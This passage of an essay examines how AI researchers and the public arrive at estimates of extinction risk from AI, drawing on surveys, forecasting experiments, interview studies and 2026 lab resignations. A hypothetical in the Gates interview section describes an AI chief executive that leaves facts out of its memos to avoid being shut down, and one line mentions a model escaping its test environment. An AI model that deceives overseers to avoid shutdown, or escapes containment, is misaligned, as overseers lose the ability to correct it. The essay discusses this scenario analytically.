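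That category is narrower than existential risk as AI Impacts worded it. O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, though one answer under disempowerment expressed a fear that people will eventually lose power as AI systems become more capable and general, which many would call an existential risk. Including these two categories, "advanced AI" (2.0%) and unspecified "safety" (1.6%) brings the total to at most 12%, or less if some answers had more than one of these labels. A reasonable range for worries of this kind is therefore 3% to 12%, depending on how generously one reads short and often vague answers.

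The median p(doom) among researchers could be 5% even if only 3% of them name extinction as their main worry. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry more about misinformation, which is already here. If every researcher had a p(doom) of exactly 5%, the share naming extinction as their main worry could be zero. A person could also put the risk at 1% and worry about nothing else because so much is at stake.

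The two results are a little hard to reconcile. If the whole 5% meant literal extinction, the expected deaths would exceed 400 million, far more than most people would attribute to bias or lost jobs. A researcher who firmly believed the figure and worried in proportion to expected harm would name extinction. Either researchers don't worry in proportion to expected harm, as most people probably don't, or many of them don't believe the 5% firmly enough for it to affect what they worry about.

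O'Donovan and colleagues interpret their result more strongly, as a corrective to the focus on long-term and speculative risks and as a sign that researchers see AI as "normal technology". Karanam, the main coder of the answers, gives a similar reading in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answering the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". But Karanam also notes that the 3% figure was about the same in universities and industry, and takes this as a sign that the language of existential risk has spread beyond a niche. The answers support the claim that extinction is rarely the first thing researchers think of, but they can't show how many would call it a serious risk if someone raised it. The "normal technology" reading also fits poorly with the 51% in the same survey who agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the team left undefined,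 is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, against 1% of those who did not.

The sample also has problems. The team emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers, in English and without offering payment. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the share who started the survey. About 5.3% finished, and the team analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts' own survey for focusing on prediction. AI Impacts cites the 4% figure and objects that the team doesn't appear to have tried to measure non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. They also warn that respondents will have understood the terms differently.

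Other answers look more like products of the two heuristics. When people in Britain picked harms from a list in an official 2023 survey, which O'Donovan and colleagues use for comparison, their fourth most common choice was worse customer service. This is hardly among the gravest dangers of AI, but almost everyone has dealt with an automated helpline, so it may come to mind easily. The evidence on affect is more mixed. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, 41% rated both the risks and the benefits of AI as high, compared with 21% of the public. Few people would do this if a single good or bad feeling decided their answers. Perhaps people who know a technology well have more than one feeling about it, or rely less on feelings.

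### Turning an impression into a number

People also have to express their impression on a scale, and the same words can stand for very different numbers. Ezra Karger, whose team ran the forecasting tournament described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), told 80,000 Hours about an interview with Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. Karger recalled that Khan claimed to be an optimist about extinction from AI and, when pressed for a number, said "maybe like 15%".

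Karger's team found a far larger effect in a survey of several hundred members of the public, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They first asked for the probability of the same extinction risks that the tournament covered. They later gave the same people eight or ten examples of rare events with their true probabilities, including a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked again, this time requiring answers in the form "1 in X".

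| Extinction by 2100 | First median | Second median | Fell by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

These people had learned about lightning, which is not evidence about whether AI will cause extinction. By Bayes' rule, a person should lower an estimate from 2% to 1 in 30 million only after seeing evidence about 600,000 times more probable if AI does not cause extinction than if it does.

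At least three things changed between the two questions, and any of them could have contributed. The first is the format. Someone who thinks in whole percentages can't give an answer between 0% and 1%, while "1 in X" lets them give a chance as small as they like. A person who just means "very unlikely" might write 1% in one format and 1 in a million in the other, which is ten thousand times smaller. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a guide to presenting numbers, suggests that frequencies may work better than percentages for chances below 1%. But it advises against comparing risks in the "1 in X" form, because some readers think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. A few of Karger's respondents may have made the same mistake and raised X to express more concern.

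The examples may also have affected the answers. Karger's team later repeated the exercise without the rarest events on the list, and several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They seem to have ranked extinction as at least as unlikely as anything on the page, without having a particular probability in mind. Finally, a researcher who repeats the question alongside a page of tiny probabilities may appear to be hinting that the first answer was too high.

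In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers disagreed about whether the probability format or the example events affected people's estimates more. One thought the format alone would change them, since 0.1% feels like a low estimate of extinction and 1 in 1,000 feels like a high one. Another expected a list of very rare events to matter more, and suggested showing one group rare events in percentages and another group common events as "1 in X". Adding a group that sees rare events as "1 in X" and one that sees common events in percentages, and assigning people to the four groups at random, would separate the effects.

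The lower answers aren't obviously better. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* summarises earlier research showing that people tend to overestimate rare events and to avoid probabilities near 0 or 1. This is partly because errors near the end of a scale can be large in only one direction. If ten people all believe a risk is 0.1%, and one carelessly writes 5%, their mean answer rises to 0.59%, and no error in the other direction could cancel that out. But 1 in 15 million looks too low for extinction from all causes combined. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet alone at about 1 in a million over a century.

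Grace replies that to her knowledge researchers have seen the effect only once, and that it is "extreme and surprising". Even if it were common, she adds, that would not show that the new answers were more reliable than the old ones. She also asks what answers of 10% or more, which many researchers gave, could mean if 5% really stood for something tiny. It would be strange if all those researchers had meant less than 1%.

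This last argument is a good defence of the high answers but a weaker one of the median. Suppose 101 people have a median of 5%, with 50 of them below it and 50 above. If everyone at or below 5% switches to 1 in 15 million, the median becomes 1 in 15 million, although the 50 most worried people haven't changed their answers. So Karger's result could occur even if almost half the public meant what they first wrote.

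It is unclear how far any of this applies to experts. A staff member at the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The staff member thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of its experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. Another commenter replied that an effect a thousand times smaller would still change the estimates enormously. When Karger spoke to 80,000 Hours in September 2024, the team had not yet tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. Many of the AI researchers in Grace's survey are an intermediate case, because they are comfortable with numbers but have thought little about this probability.

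### Specialists whose numbers also move

Even people who work on the question full time and have considered the arguments can find it hard to settle on a number. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Both asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The first asked about this happening because of too little technical research on AI safety, and the second because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Among the 44 people who replied, the median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second.

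Many added that their numbers were uncertain or unstable, or might change if they spent more time on the question. One person gave only ranges, 10 to 50% for the first question and 10 to 90% for the second.

Their comments suggest that much of the difficulty was in deciding what the questions meant, as Achen had argued about political surveys. One person answered 50% to the question about AI systems that don't do what people intended, but said the answer would be about 15% under the most plausible narrow reading. Another answered 15% to the question about too little safety research, assuming that the researchers would give their results to whoever built the AI, but would have answered about 30% if the researchers built it themselves. Some weren't sure whether to count a wonderful future as a disaster if it could have been even better. Members of the public would be unlikely to notice most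 of these distinctions, so they might give steadier answers.

The number format may have affected specialists too. Another survey that year, sent to some of the same organisations, got a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Its question also covered deliberate misuse of AI, which should have made the answers higher than Bensinger's. Bensinger had left a blank for the answer, whereas the other survey listed probabilities to choose from, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger suggested that people infer from such a list that low answers are normal. But the respondents also differed. Among those who named their employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared with 1 of 43 in the other survey, and the institute's staff gave much higher estimates than the rest.

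## Why people who work on AI can leave the question unexamined

Unlike the people in Bensinger's 2021 survey, most people in AI don't work full time on its long-term risks. They understand the technology far better than the public does and could look into the question of existential risk more easily than almost anyone, but they also have some fairly ordinary reasons for never doing so.

### Leaving it to the specialists

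Scientists depend on division of labour. A researcher who improves translation software relies on other people to design the chips, and can likewise rely on AI safety researchers to think about extinction. The neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio describes something similar in his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He was glad "that some people studied AI safety" and carried on trying to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately.

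Other researchers may well do the same. In Field's survey, 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it, so at least 40% must be in both groups. Some of them will have known the argument without knowing its name, so the share who had left the thinking to others could be well below 40%.

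The arrangement can break down if everyone assumes that somebody else has taken on the problem, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom with what they took to be other participants, one of whom seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. Of those who thought four others were listening, 31% did. But the victim need not be worse off in the larger group. If five people each have a 31% chance of acting, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them acts is

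1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 84%

In the same way, a field could have enough people working on safety even if most of its members had never looked into the subject. A survey of that field would mostly collect the impressions of people who had left the question to others. Whether enough people work on AI safety is a separate question, because one helper is enough for a seizure but AI safety may need many. It would be useful to ask researchers how many people they think are working to prevent an AI catastrophe, and to check whether those who have thought least about it give the highest numbers.

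### Careers, identity and reassuring arguments

Motivated reasoning means looking for evidence and judging it in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people can't believe whatever they like, because they need reasons that seem sound to them. Their wishes mostly affect which reasons they look for and when they stop looking. Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed this in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992) by having students test their saliva with a strip of paper that never changed colour. Students waited longer for a change and were more likely to repeat the test if they believed that an unchanged strip meant a health problem than if they believed it meant they were healthy.

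Bengio's essay is the best-known account of a similar process in an AI researcher. Before 2019, Bengio read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and understood the argument about losing control of AI without taking in what it meant for Bengio's own career. There were reassuring arguments: human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, society would gain a great deal from AI long before then, and nobody could design safety measures for machines of an unknown kind. Bengio recalls "somehow looking the other way", and attributes this to researchers wanting to see themselves as doing good and finding it painful to think their work might contribute to something terrible.

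This account is honest and plausible, but it is weak evidence that motives made the difference. Many well-informed people thought in 2019 that human-level AI was far off, and Bengio changed his estimate once ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, as someone following the evidence would. He also remembers reacting to ChatGPT by looking for its failures, which a careful scientist would do with any surprising result. To detect motivated reasoning, Ditto and Lopez had to compare people for whom the same test strip meant good news with people for whom it meant bad news. A similar test would give AI researchers the same technical paper, with an introduction that presents the result as reassuring to some and alarming to others, and count the flaws each group found.

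Researchers' opinions sometimes match their employers' interests. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They found that 82% of academics thought private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of people in industry. Some of that gap may exist because people who dislike corporate influence avoid corporate jobs. Interests can also favour worry, since a safety researcher's career depends on the risk being real. Bengio asks people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

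A person can also protect a comfortable belief by avoiding evidence against it. In *Information Avoidance* (2017), the economists Russell Golman, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein use the term only for people who know that information exists and would decline it even if it were free. Investors check their portfolios less often when markets have fallen, and many people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, choose not to take the genetic test. On this definition, a researcher who has never come across the arguments about AI isn't avoiding them. Bengio didn't avoid them in the obvious sense either, since he read Stuart Russell's book, but the paper also counts ways of not attending to information one already has.

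Many researchers who know about the arguments may just be busy. Thinking about p(doom) takes time away from writing papers, and they lose little by skipping it if the answer wouldn't change what they work on. Paying researchers to read about extinction could help show whether they are short of time or dread the answer. Those who are only short of time should accept the same fair hourly rate as for reading about chip design, while those who dread the answer should demand more.

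### Guessing what colleagues think

Researchers may also keep quiet because they misjudge one another. In a seminar where everyone is lost, each person may see that nobody is asking questions, conclude that the others understand, and keep quiet too. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, meaning that most members of a group hold a view but wrongly believe that most of the others don't. If it applied to AI risk, worried researchers would see calm colleagues, act calm themselves, and mislead one another.

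In May and June 2022, Michael and colleagues asked NLP researchers to give their own opinions and to guess how many of their peers agreed. The results cover 327 people who had each published at least two recent papers in the field. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed at least weakly that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war.

That figure can't be read as a p(doom). "Plausible" might mean 1% or 30%, and a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war could leave most of humanity alive. According to *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a summary of the results, the comments suggested that respondents read the statement in many ways, including as covering AI failures that lead to weapons launches. Others rejected the statement only because the comparison with nuclear war was too strong, and said they would have agreed with milder wording.

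There can't have been pluralistic ignorance about this statement in the strict sense, because only 36% agreed with it. Even if respondents misjudged how many colleagues were worried, those who assumed that most disagreed with the statement were right. Respondents knew their field's views fairly well on related questions. For example, 58% thought that understanding artificial general intelligence should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and respondents guessed a similar split.

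They did misjudge each other on other questions. Two thirds thought that most NLP research was of dubious scientific value, but the average guess was about 48%. In the survey's largest error, they overestimated how many agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP. Only 17% agreed, while the average guess was 47%. A researcher in 2022 could therefore easily have overestimated how many colleagues expected scaling alone to produce very powerful systems, a belief that often goes with worry about AI. Even people who were completely confident in their guesses missed by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 18.5 for people who were only slightly confident.

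About 5% of those eligible responded, and 37% of the respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter. If researchers also get their impression of the field from Twitter, their guesses about colleagues' opinions will match a sample with many Twitter users better than they match the field as a whole. The survey also took place before ChatGPT's release, so it doesn't show what researchers believe about their colleagues now.

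### Labs and universities

Existential risk from AI is easy to raise in some workplaces and awkward in others. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that take over AI research and build ever better successors. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

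All seven people who worked at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced systems, described regular discussions of such scenarios at work. One said that the leaders raised the worries themselves. By contrast, a PhD student doubted that most AI researchers "even think about this problem", and another said that anyone who raised it at a university might look like "a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that academics who don't criticise seem not to know enough. A scientist at a lab made the most serious accusation, that academics can't discuss the subject for fear of losing funding, but the study quotes nobody who worked at a university confirming it.

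Seven interviews are weak evidence about thousands of lab researchers. Even if only 65% of lab researchers had such discussions, seven chosen at random would all report them about one time in 20 (0.65⁷ ≈ 5%). The sample also wasn't random. The team invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they found through contacts and recommendations and the rest through papers and workshops, many of them on AI that improves itself. The academics they interviewed had probably thought about the subject more than their colleagues, so the real gap in attention could be wider than it appears from the interviews.

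Regular discussion doesn't guarantee that anyone hears good objections. Interviewees at the labs said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the labs, and more sceptical interviewees pointed out that labs have investors to impress. One former lab researcher gave a better reason for the labs' confidence, saying that people there had watched rapid progress refute one sceptical argument after another. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that many of these people have repeatedly been right, but argues that this doesn't make their next forecast right. He also thinks that living among colleagues who work with "a religious energy" distorts anyone's judgement. If so, someone who moves from a university to a lab might think about the risk far more often and still meet fewer people who would challenge their conclusions.

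### Private fears and public statements

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a warning on X that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes posts in which he claimed that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, anyone who relies on these leaders' public statements will underestimate how worried the leaders are.

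Several colleagues backed Coxon within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Fortune (2026) reports that Joe Benton, a third Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was also worried but did not know what probability to put on literal extinction, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

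City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic replied that it had always been open about the risks and had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Anthropic also directed CNN to a follow-up post in which Hubinger stressed that current models pose little danger. Neither reply addresses whether executives sound calmer in public than in private. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond.

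These replies are good evidence that some senior people at the labs take the risk of extinction seriously, but much weaker evidence for the gap Coxon described, because hardly any of them compare what a particular leader says in public and in private. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* points out that outsiders can't verify that gap. People who agreed with Coxon also had more reason to reply than people who didn't. Lambert thinks a substantial group of lab employees share his views but isn't sure they are a majority.

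Critics suspect the companies of the opposite distortion, exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon gave up equity to leave, which suggests that he, at least, was sincere. But the companies' interests don't show whether they exaggerate or downplay the danger, because a company about to sell shares wants to look powerful to investors and safe to regulators.

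A list experiment could measure the gap between what staff believe and what they say under their own names. A random half of them would see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half would do the same with those four plus a fifth, that AI has more than a 10% chance of causing human extinction within ten years. Averages of 2.1 and 2.5 would imply that about 40% agree with the fifth statement, though nobody could tell which individuals did. Researchers could then compare that figure with the share who say so under their own names. The method needs hundreds of people, so it would work for employees in general but not for a dozen executives.

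Coxon also gave different reasons why staff at OpenAI and Anthropic fail to act on the question. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but kept going because they believed that no rival would be as responsible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that if the company moved too slowly, the wrong people would end up controlling the technology, according to *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Someone who accepts this argument can keep working at the company whether their p(doom) is 2% or 40%, so they have little practical reason to find out which figure is closer.

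### How alarm can spread without examination

A researcher who puts the risk at 25% may have examined the question no more than one who puts it at 1%, because either could be deferring to others. Deference can also spread one answer through a whole community in an information cascade. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), by the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, describes how people who speak in turn hear the earlier conclusions without the reasons behind them, until each new speaker does better to ignore their own judgement and follow the others.

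Suppose a hundred researchers each spend an evening on the arguments and come away with the impression that the risk is serious or that it isn't. The two possibilities start out equally likely, and each impression has a two in three chance of being correct, so its likelihood ratio is 2. The researchers then announce their verdicts one by one.

| Speaker | Own impression | Odds of serious risk, from earlier verdicts | Odds after adding own impression | Verdict |
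|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | serious | 1:1 | 2:1 | serious |
| Ben | serious | 2:1 | 4:1 | serious |
| Chloe | not serious | 4:1 | 2:1 | serious |
| Dev | not serious | 4:1 | 2:1 | serious |

Chloe would have said "serious" whatever she had concluded on her own, so Dev learns nothing from her verdict. He is in the same position she was, and so is everyone who speaks after him. By the time the hundredth person speaks, the group is unanimous, but its verdict is still based on two evenings of reading.

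If the first two speakers had both thought the risk wasn't serious, the same process would have led the rest of the group to agree with them. When each person's own impression is right two-thirds of the time, the first two speakers are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. If they disagree, their views cancel out and the next two speakers start the process again. One cascade in five therefore settles on the wrong answer. If 101 researchers wrote down their impressions before hearing anyone else's, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt had students guess in turn which of two urns a ball had come from. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made one possible.

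People who discuss p(doom) usually give percentages, which reveal more than a yes or no, so a strict cascade is less likely. They can still count the same evidence twice. A memo with a likelihood ratio of 4 should raise a reader's estimate from 5% to about 17%. If she hears its conclusion from two friends who both read the memo, and treats them as independent sources, her estimate will end up near 46%. Errors can spread in the same way. In *‘Gambling with our lives’*, Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman reported Hubinger's estimate as under 10% when it was over 10%, and a reader who relied on their article would have had no reason to suspect the error.

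Estimates are high among people who lead work on AI safety. In February 2026, before a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, the organisers asked participants for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The organisers didn't specify AI as the cause, and one respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Even so, a 25% probability is odds of 1 to 3, more than six times the odds implied by the 5% median among AI researchers in general.

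One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared views, given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then presented the poll as agreement among leaders. An organiser accepted that the guest list favoured people focused on existential risk, but replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos, and that participants' votes had soon decided which memos got the most attention. The complaint about memos mostly concerned another part of the survey, on whether the field should do more about people using AI to seize power. The guest list matters more to the 25% figure, because people who think the risk is tiny rarely lead organisations that try to prevent it. The median would therefore be high even if everyone there had reasoned alone.

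The answers vary too much to look like the product of a simple cascade, in which people copy each other. They ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. But respondents could have worked out their own numbers from borrowed premises, such as how soon very capable AI will arrive. The organisers could find out more by asking for two estimates, one based only on the respondent's own reasoning and one that also takes account of what other people think. If the second set of estimates bunched together much more than the first, that would suggest deference has a large effect on the answers.

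### Why deferring can be sensible

Nobody can examine everything. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. He argued that people are often more rational when they trust an expert than when they insist on thinking for themselves. Chloe's case supports this. She will be right 67% of the time if she trusts her own evening of reading, and 80% of the time if she goes along with two earlier speakers who agree.

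It is harder to defer to experts about existential risk from AI than about physics. The experts have no record of correctly predicting such events, and a newcomer who wants to trust a distinguished computer scientist can choose Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%, or LeCun, who puts it near zero. Deferring makes more sense on narrower questions. A researcher can reasonably take a colleague's word that a model broke out of its test environment, because other people can check the claim, and still form her own view of what follows from it.

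Deferring also deprives other people of evidence. Chloe improves her own chances of being right by going along with Ana and Ben, but Dev never learns that her own reading gave her the opposite impression. She could avoid this by announcing both that impression and her final verdict. Dev could then draw on three evenings of reading, and with his own doubts added, the odds would be even.

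## What a conversation or a short text changes among researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, talked to 97 AI researchers about the future of their field and presented the main arguments for concern about existential risk from AI. Five to six months later, about half of those who answered a follow-up email said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. In the survey described earlier, Field gave experts a short text to read instead and found no clear effect on their opinions. The two results may be compatible, because Gates and Field measured very different things.

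### Who agreed to talk

Gates picked 92 of the 97 interviewees at random from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations, according to *Interviews*, the project's web page. The conversations took 40 to 60 minutes over Zoom, and Gates paid the interviewees.

The invitation did not mention AI safety. In an online discussion of the transcripts, Gates recalled that usually under 5% of the conference authors responded, and that this tilted the sample towards friendly, sociable people who had spare time and wanted to help, talk about their work or earn the money. Such a sample shouldn't contain unusually many people who were already worried about AI. But friendly people may give kinder answers than average when an interviewer asks whether the conversation helped them.

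They were also young, with a median age of about 30, and 38 of them were PhD students. Gates suspects in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022) that older people with established careers have more settled views of the world and are harder to persuade. If so, the same interviews would have changed professors' views less.

Of the 97 researchers, 76% had heard of AI safety in some form, and 41% had heard of AI alignment. One reader of the transcripts objected that many AI researchers know the arguments well, and that many have read at least part of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI. Gates replied that this was true of the five recommended researchers, but that most of the conference authors had not thought much about the world more than 50 years ahead.

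### The arguments, and what researchers said to them

Gates first asked whether AI would ever become general enough to do every current job, including those of a scientist or a chief executive. Gates called this AGI. At some point in the conversation, 75% said it would happen. Those who thought it never would mostly said they couldn't see current progress leading to it.

Gates then asked the interviewee to imagine owning an AI chief executive and telling it to maximise profit without running out of money, exploiting people or causing side effects. Nobody knows how to turn wishes like these into mathematics that a machine can optimise. Gates asked what the interviewee thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will therefore fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

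In the next part of the story, the AI needs human approval for its big plans and has to describe each one in a one-page memo. If a memo includes certain facts, people shut the AI down, which reduces profit. The AI therefore has a reason to deceive its owners by leaving those facts out, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. This is an example of instrumental convergence, and Gates again asked whether the argument held.

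Researchers were split on both arguments. Some expected engineers to solve the problem during normal development, or testers to catch it before release. Others said that people have conflicting goals too and society copes, or that AI doesn't need to be perfectly aligned. The usual replies to the memo story were that nobody would give an AI a goal with such consequences, and that people or other AI systems would be supervising it. Seventeen people were more worried about misuse, and 11 thought humanity faced larger dangers than AGI. Many assumed that governments, companies or society in general were dealing with the problem or soon would, and this reliance on others also lets researchers leave the question alone in the first place.

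Opinions were not very stable even within the hour. Gates's team labelled each response in the transcripts. Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 called it both. Some may have changed their minds, and others may have accepted one half of the argument and rejected the other. The labels are rough, because one person did most of the labelling and nobody checked all of it.

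People who had already heard of alignment were only modestly more likely to call the first argument valid. About 25 of the 40 who knew the term did so, compared with 30 of the roughly 57 who didn't. Within minutes of first hearing it, more than half of the newcomers accepted an argument that specialists have debated for years. They may have agreed because the argument is good, or because it is easy to agree on a video call.

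### A researcher who agreed and did not move

*Interviews* reports that 83 of the 97 let Gates publish an anonymous transcript, so readers can see how interviewees expressed agreement. In *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22* (2022), a computational neuroscientist expected life in 50 years to be much like today's with better technology. The neuroscientist thought climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war seemed more likely than AI to make society collapse, and that general AI was more than 50 years away because it would take many steps, any of which could fail.

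The neuroscientist accepted the argument about designers' intentions ("Oh, I completely agree") and added that no company or society could settle on what goal to give such a system anyway. In response to the memo story, the neuroscientist thought it ridiculous to tell a robot chief executive to maximise profit rather than happiness, but said that even a better goal could produce all sorts of harm in a large system. The neuroscientist had not heard of AI alignment and, when Gates explained it, agreed that failures would be much worse in a general AI than in today's image classifiers.

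At the end Gates asked whether anything had changed. "I don't think I've particularly changed my mind about anything," the neuroscientist answered.

The neuroscientist agreed readily because the argument fitted an existing worry, that companies deploy systems nobody understands. But the argument didn't address the neuroscientist's cruxes, the questions whose answers would have changed the conclusion. When Gates asked what it would take to start working on the problem, the neuroscientist named strong evidence that generally intelligent systems were near, or a sign that the neuroscientist's own research was adding to the danger. Gates didn't expect computational neuroscience to contribute much to the risk or the danger to arrive within a couple of years, and mentioned a published estimate of around 2060. The neuroscientist concluded that the subject was "something to get to eventually".

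A person can therefore accept the main argument for existential risk without changing their p(doom), or at least without changing their plans. The number of researchers who call an argument valid is weak evidence of how many would worry more after hearing it.

### A researcher whose view moved

In another conversation, Gates interviewed a professor who had already spent hundreds of hours on AI safety. The professor admired the field but expected its methods to fall short, and thought that people alive today would probably be horrified by the future in any case, because whatever came after us would not keep our values. Gates's reaction made the professor wonder whether this view was unusual, even among people who worry about AI. At the end, the professor said the interview's main effect was new uncertainty about how mainstream these opinions were.

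The interview changed what the professor believed about other people but, as far as one can tell, not what the professor expected from AI. A listener's surprise was enough to cause the change, without an argument. If Gates had emailed to ask whether the interview had affected the professor's beliefs, the professor could honestly have said yes.

### What people said had changed

Gates asked 58 of 97 interviewees whether they had changed their minds about anything during the interview, and 24 (41%) said yes. But Gates added the question partway through the project and tended to skip it with people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they seemed frustrated. If none of the other 39 had changed their minds, the share would be 25%.

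Some people also changed what they said about AGI. Of the 30 who said at some point that it would never happen, nine also estimated when it would. The team checked the order in four of these nine cases, and each time the estimate came later in the conversation, which is consistent with the person having reconsidered. Two of the nine expected AGI within 50 years, three in 50 to 200 years, and four in more than 200 years. Going from "never" to "in more than 200 years" would hardly affect what anyone works on today, but it may affect how they respond to later arguments, because people who thought AGI impossible were much less likely to accept the case for concern.

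Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the participants two yes-or-no questions, and 82 replied. 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work. Non-response bias can't have distorted the 51% much, because it would only fall to about 43% even if none of the other 15 of the 97 participants had felt any effect.

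Among the 50 people who answered both questions, those who reported changing their minds during the interview were more likely to report a lasting effect at follow-up, with a correlation of 0.49. The changes they noticed during the interview may have lasted. The correlation may also arise because some people are readier than others to tell a pleasant interviewer that a conversation was worthwhile, and would do so both times.

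Other patterns fit less well with the idea that the arguments caused the changes. People who had found the arguments valid were no more likely to report a lasting effect than people who hadn't, although about 80 replies may have been too few to reveal a modest difference. None of those who reported doing something new at work had said in the interview that they might be interested in working on alignment. Gates had the impression that people who had never thought about AGI revised their estimates most readily, as Petty and Cacioppo's theory of persuasion would predict, but the follow-up data were too noisy to confirm this.

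### An effect on what, compared with what?

In the follow-up, Gates did not ask researchers which way their beliefs had moved. A researcher who became less worried would answer yes, and so would one who became more worried. Gates also did not ask for a p(doom) before and after, as Kestin and Soares later asked their Harvard audience for a range. We therefore can't tell from the 51% whether average concern rose, fell or stayed the same.

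It also has no comparison group. AI can change a lot in half a year, and during this period OpenAI unveiled DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions and surprised many people. Someone whose beliefs shifted because of DALL-E 2 could easily have credited the interview, and might have been partly right if the interview was the reason they paid attention.

An interviewer can change people's opinions just by asking them to explain their views, without arguing for anything. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* describes a study in which an AI interviewer asked people to justify their answers about immigration and tariffs. When the researchers asked again later, views on both subjects had become slightly more polarised. An hour of talking about the future of AI could have a similar effect on a machine learning researcher, whatever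 arguments came up.

The remedy would be a second group, chosen at random, who spend an hour with the same friendly interviewer discussing another topic, such as AI in medicine. If 35% of them also reported a lasting effect on their beliefs about the future of AI, only 16 of Gates's 51 percentage points would be due to the arguments about risk. Gates would have needed about 150 people in each group to detect a difference of that size reliably, or about 300 hour-long video calls in total.

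### Field's reading experiment

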